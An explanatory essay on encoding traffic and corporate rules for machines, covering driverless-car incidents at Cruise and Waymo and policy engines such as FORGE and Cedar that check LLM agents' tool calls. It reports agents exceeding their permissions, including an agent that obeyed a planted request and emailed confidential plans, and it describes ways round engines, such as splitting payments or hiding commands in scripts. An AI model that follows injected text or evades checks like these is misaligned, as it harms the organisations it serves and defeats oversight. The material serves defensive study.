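A camera can detect a marked lane but not "safe_on_left", because whether a pass is safe depends on what the other vehicles will do over the next few seconds and on how much risk is acceptable. The word "safe" in q₂ therefore stands for a dynamics model and a risk threshold, which are the two things a shield needs. "With due care" and "without impeding traffic" involve similar judgements. Treating such terms as plain labels keeps the theory simple but moves the hardest part of the law into the labelling function.

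Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, tried to define some of these terms in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises one interpretation of the legal duty of care. They concede that absolute safety is impossible, since a car surrounded by traffic can't prevent another driver from hitting it. A car that allowed for the worst that everyone else might do could never drive. They also reject defining careful driving as never affecting other road users, because a driver who followed that rule would block traffic. RSS therefore sets duties that a driver can keep, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

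For that duty, *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance to the vehicle in front as

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. During its reaction time ρ, the rear car might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least b, while the front car brakes with at most B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

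Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. The reaction time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then

d = 15 + 1 + 17²/8 − 15²/16 ≈ 38 metres

If the engineer assumes that the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 20 metres. The 2020 paper defines b as the minimum "reasonable" braking, so somebody still has to choose a number for what is reasonable. The formula is progress, because a regulator can read that number and argue about it.

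As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains, a car that keeps the minimum distance may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. A car that gets too close must carry out a set evasive manoeuvre, called the proper response, within the reaction time. RSS permits and forbids actions much as a shield does, but it uses a formula instead of searching through possible futures.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a set of rules with a mathematical proof that anyone who follows them will avoid collisions. The proof assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than B. If that car hits a fallen tree and stops dead, its deceleration is far above B, and the rear car would need 52 metres instead of 38. The theorem also does not cover a car whose sensors overestimate the gap.

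RSS covers only part of traffic law because its theorem is about collisions. A car can keep every minimum distance and still illegally pass a school bus that is letting children off.

### What the Cruise car inferred in San Francisco

Neither Waymo nor Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, is known to use deontic logic. Neither has published its driving software, so outsiders have to use official and commissioned reports to infer the rules their cars followed.

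The most detailed of these is about a collision on 2 October 2023. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and filed a redacted version of the analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). At about 9:30 p.m., a pedestrian was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The times below are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

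| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in the wheel readings triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

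Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. To miss the pedestrian by braking alone, the car would have had to request the brakes at the moment she landed. But there was an earlier failure of prediction. The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the planning software only checked whether either path would conflict with the car's own and did not account for what would happen if the two collided.

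The second movement had a different cause. Just before contact, the laser sensors that the collision detector relied on had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. This poor tracking data led the software to locate her beside the car and register a side impact.

For a side collision, the software chose an outermost lane stop, which is meant to get the car away from moving traffic. This is less drastic than the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and kept driving. The car dragged the pedestrian, who was underneath it, about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

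Her feet and lower legs were visible in a side camera's view from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A monitor for mechanical faults finally stopped the car after detecting that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others.

The main fault was therefore in the labels. The collision detector supplied a false fact about the impact, the map supplied another about the lane, and the software applied its response to a wrong picture. But I think the response rule was also at fault, as far as one can tell from a redacted report. For collision responses, the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. It could therefore treat the struck object as a person, be wrong about where she was, and still permit the car to move. A simpler rule would forbid moving after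 any possible contact with a person until someone had checked that the way was clear:

maybe_hit_person, not_checked ⇒ O(¬move)

This rule does not require the car to identify the side of the impact or the edge of the lane, so neither error could have made it fail. Cars that follow it will sometimes block a lane after hitting a traffic cone, but Exponent's comparison with human drivers supports accepting that drawback. Exponent found that an alert driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

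People at Cruise also had a duty to report the collision. Cruise's lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials the next day. Cruise planned to let a video show what had happened, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The lawyers found no proof of intent to mislead. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

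### Waymo and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped while the signals are on. Georgia has a similar law. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus whose red lights were flashing and whose stop arm was out. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the bus's other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

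Waymo gave its explanation in the recall notice it filed with NHTSA that December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

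In deontic terms, which are not Waymo's, the cars had two norms:

- s₁: bus_signals ⇒ O(stay)
- s₂: impeding_priority_vehicle ⇒ O(¬stay)

In practice, s₂ outranked s₁. According to Waymo, the feature behind s₂ existed before the August release, but the misbehaviour appeared only with that release. The explanation therefore involves two faults. The new prediction method wrongly activated s₂, and the wrong priority let s₂ override s₁. If s₁ had ranked higher, the car would have stayed where it was despite the bad prediction.

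The remedy fits this reading, because the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. The episode also shows a limit to the advantage of keeping rules in a separate file. An inspector who compared the rules before and after August might have found no difference, because the change was in the predictor.

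The published counts of violations measure different things:

| Source of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's recall report | Citations it linked to this behaviour, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin's school district | Violations it documented | 19, later more than 20 |
| Atlanta's public schools | Violations they recorded | 6 |

The two lower rows come from *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, and from Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

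### Violations after the fix

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, and it refused a request from Austin's school district to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025), but the violations continued.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed an incident from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

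These preliminary findings suggest that the car had the right rule but applied it to incorrect information about the scene. A person had become part of the labelling function, so their error had the same effect as a detector's. The car was already lawfully stopped, and the human check removed its only reason to stay there, even though designers often treat such checks as the safe option when software is unsure. A more cautious design could have required a second confirmation for any answer that lifts a duty to stop, while immediately accepting any answer that imposes one.

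Another violation occurred on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, which had not established a probable cause in its preliminary account. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the November 2025 update, and it is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator's filing hides the total number of incidents, and that Waymo reports no citations since March. The review is not a finding that the remedy failed, but the January case shows that correcting the order of two norms can't help when "bus_signals" is wrongly set to false.

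On 20 November 2026 Waymo announced two more recalls, one of them for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). An officer's raised hand creates a duty to stop, even at a green light, so a car that misses the signal breaches that duty. For the delivery robot, an officer's signal lifted a ban, so a robot that missed it only lost time. The cars may have failed to recognise the gesture, or they may have recognised it but ranked it below the traffic light. These faults would need different repairs.

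The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions. Waymo had already filed a recall over freeway construction zones that June (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In November, it kept all 4,488 cars off freeways as an interim remedy. This prevents the breach by giving up the task, like the shield that never lets the robot leave the kerb. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the hand signals.

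### What crash comparisons show about compliance

Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, a figure that Rivers repeats. If the comparison is fair, this is a large benefit and some evidence that the cars break traffic rules less often than people do. Many serious crashes follow from speeding, drink-driving or running a red light, so a fleet that broke those rules as often as people do would be unlikely to have so few.

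The comparison is fair only if the human drivers were on similar roads at similar times, and if "serious" means the same thing for both groups. The figure is also the company's own, which is a reason for caution. But serious crashes are harder to leave unreported than minor ones, so they are a better basis for comparison.

Even a fair comparison of crashes leaves out most breaches. None of the 12 school-bus citations or the 11 closed-lane incidents involved a collision, so they add nothing to a crash count. If one illegal pass in 10,000 hits a child, the chance that 25 such passes produce even one collision is about 0.25 per cent. The law requires drivers to stop every time because they can't tell which pass will hit a child.

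Counting violations directly is better, but the counts need a suitable denominator. At two million miles a week, 12 citations in seven weeks come to about one for every 1.2 million miles. That rate is low partly because most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. The useful figure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car failed to remain stopped.

School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these totals don't show which group is more likely to obey the law. Testing Waymo's claim that its cars are better than people around school buses requires encounter rates for both.

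Cars can also have a good safety record when one of their rules has never been tested in a hard case. Before October 2023, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the 3/n rule used earlier for detectors, this record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the injury rate was below about one in 1.7 million miles. It could not show how the software would respond with someone under the car. Crash statistics would also record the October collision as one serious crash, without separating the first impact, which the car probably could not have avoided, from the dragging, which it could have avoided by staying where it was.

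## Policy engines for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software in a fixed format. A call to an email tool, for example, names the recipient and includes the text. A policy engine is software outside the model that checks each call against written rules and allows or denies it. "Policy" here means rules like a company's, not a learned function that picks actions. The fixed format makes the rules easier to apply than those for a driverless car, which has to work out from sensor data whether a bus is signalling.

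Putting the rules in the model's instructions is simpler than using a policy engine, but the model may not follow them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, not to leak confidential data. They then asked it to summarise a document that contained a planted request for secret files. In all five trials, the agent emailed fictional top-secret merger plans to the outside address in the planted text. With a policy engine, the same agent leaked nothing in five trials under each of three configurations, and still completed every legitimate task. The average run took between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds with the engine, compared with 5.3 without it.

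### One email through the engine

The engine in those trials is called FORGE. It keeps a graph of events, meaning messages, tool calls and tool results, and records which earlier events may have influenced each one. Suppose the agent has read the vendor's document (event v₃) and a sensitive internal file (v₅), and now calls the email tool with an outside address (v₆). FORGE handles the call in four steps:

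1. It holds the call before the email leaves.
2. Ordinary code turns the call and its history into facts: ExternalSend(v₆), UntrustedInput(v₃), SensitiveInput(v₅), DependsOn(v₆, v₃) and DependsOn(v₆, v₅).
3. A logic program derives everything that follows from these facts and the rules.
4. If the program derives Deny(v₆), FORGE blocks the email and sends the agent an explanation. If it derives only Allow(v₆), the email goes out. If it derives neither, a default applies.

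The rules are in Datalog, a logic language that always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts. Three of them matter most here:

- UntrustedInput(e) → Tainted(e)
- DependsOn(e, e′) ∧ Tainted(e′) → Tainted(e)
- ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a) → Deny(a)

The second rule applies to its own results, so the label "tainted" passes along a chain of any length. A matching pair of rules spreads "has secret" from the internal file. The email carries both labels, so the third rule denies it. These rules allow reading either file and sending an email, so an engine that checked each call in isolation would have allowed them all.

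Nobody can tell which words in a conversation influenced a model's next output, so FORGE treats each output as depending on everything in the model's context. This is cautious, but if the context includes an untrusted document, FORGE also marks emails the model writes as tainted when the document didn't affect them.

### What Cedar and Rego express

Many companies already use policy engines to control what people and programs may access. Two common rule languages are Rego, which belongs to the Open Policy Agent project, and Cedar, from Amazon Web Services. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids a type of request, with optional conditions. Here is a simplified rule set for an agent that pays invoices:

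```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
  when   { resource.highValue }
  unless { context.treasuryApproved };
```

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The order of the rules doesn't matter. If a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule. An error in a permit rule can therefore only block a request. But if the forbid rule above fails because an invoice has no "highValue" field, the payment goes through. Cedar's validator is meant to catch such mistakes in advance by checking each rule against a list of the fields that exist.

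Cedar's developers kept the language small so that programs could analyse it. *Cedar* (2024) describes proofs of its main properties in the proof assistant Lean. A second tool compares two rule sets and either proves that they allow exactly the same requests or produces a request on which they differ. The developers found Cedar far faster than Rego.

In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue that the policy languages used by Cedar and Open Policy Agent cover only permissions and prohibitions. Neither has a construct for a duty that arises because the engine allowed an action, such as a duty to log access to a dataset within 60 seconds. A policy writer can add a separate rule that checks whether the log entry exists, but has to link it to the access by hand. Joshi and colleagues also object to how the engines resolve conflicts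 between rules. In Cedar a prohibition always overrides a permission, and by their account Open Policy Agent relies on the order in which it loads rule files.

### A payment with a duty attached

Their own engine, AgenticRei, adds obligations, waivers and priorities between named rules. Their main example is an agent that makes payments for a company:

- A prohibition bans the agent from making high-value payments.
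- A permission allows a payment if the agent presents an approval issued by the treasury authority that the rules name.
- A duty, attached to that permission, requires the agent to file a report with the US Treasury's financial-crimes office within 15 days.
- A waiver cancels the duty if the other party is legally exempt from such reports.
- One priority ranks the permission above the prohibition, and another ranks the waiver above the duty.

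Suppose the agent tries to pay a large invoice. Code at the edge of the agent's software extracts the actor, the action and its target, and labels the payment "high-value". If the payment has no approval, only the prohibition applies, and the engine blocks it. If it has one, the permission outranks the prohibition, and the engine allows the payment. The engine then also registers the duty to report, unless the other party is exempt.

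The priorities work much like those in defeasible deontic logic. Cedar can also express the prohibition and its exception, as the "unless" clause above shows, but the author has to write the exception into the prohibition itself. The larger gain is in the duty and its waiver. Joshi and colleagues report that financial services firms relax an agent's confirmation requirements bit by bit until it has far more power than anyone decided to give it. Named rules also help with this problem, because raising a threshold that is written in the rules leaves a record.

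The printed example contains a slip. AgenticRei denies whatever the rules don't explicitly permit, and the example's only permission requires treasury approval, so the agent can't pay even a small bill without approval unless another rule set allows it. If it gets approval for a small bill, it also has to file the report.

AgenticRei is a prototype. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took under 10 milliseconds, including less than one for the logical query. The prototype doesn't yet check the cryptographic signatures on approvals, and the researchers are still connecting it to production agent software. They report no trials with agents, so there are no violation rates to compare.

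Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the engine can't guarantee that the agent fulfills its reporting duty. The engine issues the duty deterministically, registering it before the agent receives the result of its payment. It then adds a description of the duty to the tool's result, tracks the deadline and alerts somebody if the deadline passes. But the agent receives the duty as another instruction in its text, which it may ignore, as the GPT-4.1-mini agent ignored its instruction about confidential data. The researchers propose having the recipient issue a signed receipt, which would let an auditor prove that a report arrived but wouldn't make the agent send one.

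### Putting the duty before the act

Blocking can't force an agent to act, but it can make one action a condition of another. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to do this with Copilot Chat, a coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Under their rules, the assistant may not publish code until security scanners have passed every recent edit. In one case, it wrote a search function open to attack through the search box. The code passed its ordinary tests, but FORGE blocked the attempt to publish because no scan had followed the edit. The assistant then ran the scanner, fixed the flaw it found, scanned the code again and published it. A scan run before the edit wouldn't have counted, because the rule requires the edit to be in the scan's history.

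A second test used a team of agents that assess drug side effects and need approval before consulting a US government database. The agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and they reached the correct answer in all 15 trials either way. FORGE increased the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds because agents had to request approval and try again.

An agent can't report a payment before making it, but an engine could refuse the next payment until the agent has filed that report. This limits the backlog to one missing report, provided the agent still has payments to make.

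### Violations, task success and delay

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on two sets of simulated customer-service tasks, 50 for an airline and 114 for a shop. Three models attempted each task four times with FORGE and four times without it, and their instructions always included the company's full written rules. FORGE blocked 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline trials and 153 calls in 131 of the 1,368 shop trials. The blocked calls included attempts to cancel ineligible bookings and to add bags that nobody had requested.

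With these calls blocked, the average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the shop tasks, probably because the explanations for each denial helped agents correct themselves. One of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE. The typical decision took less than a millisecond, and tasks took at most 7 per cent longer.

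The benchmark mostly checks the final state of the company's database, so it misses some rule violations. In 17 shop trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the rules forbid. The agent still received full marks in 13 of them.

The trade-off was much worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants text in tool results to try to redirect the agent. The table shows averages for GPT-4o agents, all of which also had the user's request repeated after every batch of tool results.

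| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, no important action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, rules on where each detail came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The strictest rules stopped two thirds of ordinary work, since an agent that reads its email has nearly always read something untrusted. The rules in the last row allow a payment after untrusted reading if, for instance, the account number came from the user. They restored much of the lost work, but the agent still failed at more than a third of its ordinary tasks, which would make it hard to sell. The benchmark also counts some attempts that FORGE blocked as successful attacks. Excluding those lowers the last figure for attacks from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent. The remaining successful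 attacks were in the agent's final written answers, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

FORGE guarantees that an action the rules deny never happens, but only if every relevant action passes through the engine and the facts describe events correctly. Software that opens its own network connection, for example, can bypass the engine.

### Which labels come from another model?

Code can read a recipient's address from a tool call with practically no error, but it can't tell whether a paragraph reveals something private. In another deployment of FORGE, one person's assistant was split into four agents, including a private agent and an agent that answers the person's manager. When the manager's agent asked about free times, the private agent's first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and stress about a failed pitch. A rule forbids giving reasons for being busy, and a language model decides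 whether a reply gives any. The model flagged the reply, and the private agent's second attempt listed only times.

Another rule in that deployment bars clients from project data without a vice-president's approval. Code checks for a recorded approval, so rewording a request can't get past this rule, but it might get past the one about reasons, which relies on the model's verdict. That verdict is a learned label, like a detector's "no person on the crossing", and Palumbo and colleagues say its error rate under deliberate pressure is unknown.

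Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed AgentSpec for several kinds of agent. It computes its labels in code. Each rule names a trigger, a condition and a response, which can be to stop, ask the user, carry out a set action or have the language model reconsider. For example, one rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, so it also blocks harmless pouring when the list is incomplete. A rule that looks for destructive commands in a program has the opposite weakness, because it lets through any command missing from its list.

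In simulated household tasks, the robot carried out between 0 and 79 per cent of dangerous instructions without AgentSpec, depending on the type of hazard, and none with it. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent when AgentSpec was used. Agents that write programs tried to run code in 422 of 750 risky tasks, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The researchers, playing the user, then approved 58 of the flagged programs as harmless, so about one warning in six was a false alarm. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds. Because people wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would handle unfamiliar ones.

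ShieldAgent relies on models at nearly every stage. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, used GPT-4o to extract temporal-logic rules from policy documents. When an agent acts, models and other tools decide which statements are true, and a program checks the formulas. The result feeds a calculation in which each rule has a learned weight. ShieldAgent allows an action if

P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε

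where the two probabilities measure how well acting and not acting fit the weighted rules, and the operator sets ε. Suppose acting breaks one rule with a weight of 0.2 and not acting breaks none. The probabilities come to 0.45 and 0.55, a difference of −0.10, so an operator who sets ε to −0.15 lets the agent break that rule. Chen and colleagues chose soft weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating them all as absolute caused too many false alarms. The price is that no prohibition is strictly binding.

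ShieldAgent judged about 91 per cent of cases correctly on the researchers' own benchmark of web tasks, with false alarms in about 5 per cent. It took 31 to 34 seconds per case. When it gave a web agent feedback after each step in live use, the share of completed tasks that followed all the rules rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on the code-hosting site GitLab and from 46.8 to 65.3 per cent on a shopping site.

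### Allowed calls with forbidden results

Some tools are so general that a call to them reveals little about its effect. A call to run a program, for example, could add two numbers or erase a disk. AgentSpec searches the program's text for telltale commands, and FORGE's publishing rule searches terminal commands for the words "git push". If those words are instead inside a script that the agent runs, the rule doesn't apply unless the engine also inspects the script.

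An agent can also get around a limit by splitting one action into several smaller ones. Suppose it may pay up to $10,000 without approval and receives an invoice for $27,000. If it pays in three instalments of $9,000, an engine that checks each payment separately allows them all. The agent needn't intend to evade the limit, because it may have learned that smaller payments go through. This is norm avoidance, and preventing it requires a rule about totals. FORGE can express such a rule, for example by blocking further edits once the coding assistant has changed more than 1,000 lines without a scan. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so other software has to supply the running total.

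A label may also be less strict than the norm it represents. FORGE's airline rules require the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but any earlier confirmation in the conversation meets this requirement. If a customer agrees to a seat change, that agreement also counts as confirmation of a later cancellation.

### Turning policy documents into rules

A hospital or university may have hundreds of written rules, so researchers increasingly use language models to translate them into formal rules. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) translated the regulations of a university in Thailand with Mistral 7B, a small open model. The model correctly classified 86.9 per cent of 443 rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. Its main error was to classify permissions as obligations, as it did with 22 of the 75 permissions, which would turn a rule such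 as "Students may live off campus" into a requirement to live off campus.

The model missed almost every permission in lease contracts. Leases often state that a tenant "shall be entitled to" something, and the model treated "shall" as a sign of duty. Larger models might do better, but this shows that a translator can learn the phrasing of one kind of document instead of the difference between duties and permissions.

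Published accuracy figures depend heavily on what counts as correct. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) translated access rules into Rego. Of the 371 results that compiled, 98.9 per cent passed tests that a forbidden request is denied, but only 82.2 per cent passed tests that a legitimate request is allowed. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rule set that denies everything would pass all the denial tests. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counted a translation as correct if it compiled, passed a style check and passed both kinds of test. By this standard, a model working from a single prompt correctly translated 15.3 per cent of 372 rules, and a pipeline with intermediate checks correctly translated 50.3 per cent. Most failures were rules for which the system produced no translation, which is safer than producing a wrong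 one.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) used Cedar's analysis tool to prove whether a translation allows exactly the same requests as a reference version, which is a stricter standard than testing. Direct translation met this standard in 132 of 200 cases. The paper's system met it in 178, by having a person or a second model approve the meaning of each sentence before the system wrote the rules.

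Even then, an early misreading can pass every later check. In their example, band members may download the band's new album. If the translator records "band member" as a general role, members of any band can download it. The rules are still consistent, and the prover confirms that they match the approved meaning. Only a reviewer who notices that the rules don't require the member to belong to this particular band can catch the mistake.

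Rules can also be too strict for an agent to do its work. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated a policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar and applied it to recordings of earlier runs. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues, who work at the company Sondera, present this as broad coverage. But two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change, and a recorded agent can't do that in response to a denial. The test therefore doesn't show whether an agent running under these rules could still update a record.

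Even a reliable policy engine can't enforce a rule that nobody has translated into its formal language. In FORGE's tests, the airline and the shop both told agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the formal rules didn't include this instruction. In airline turns that used tools, agents made several calls at once 34.5 per cent of the time without FORGE and 34.0 per cent with it.

Duties are especially likely to be lost when a language model translates written policies for a policy engine. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) found 31 remaining errors in its translations, and in 18 of them the model had failed to record a stated permission or duty as one. The duties it did record went into a separate table that is not exported to the policy engine.
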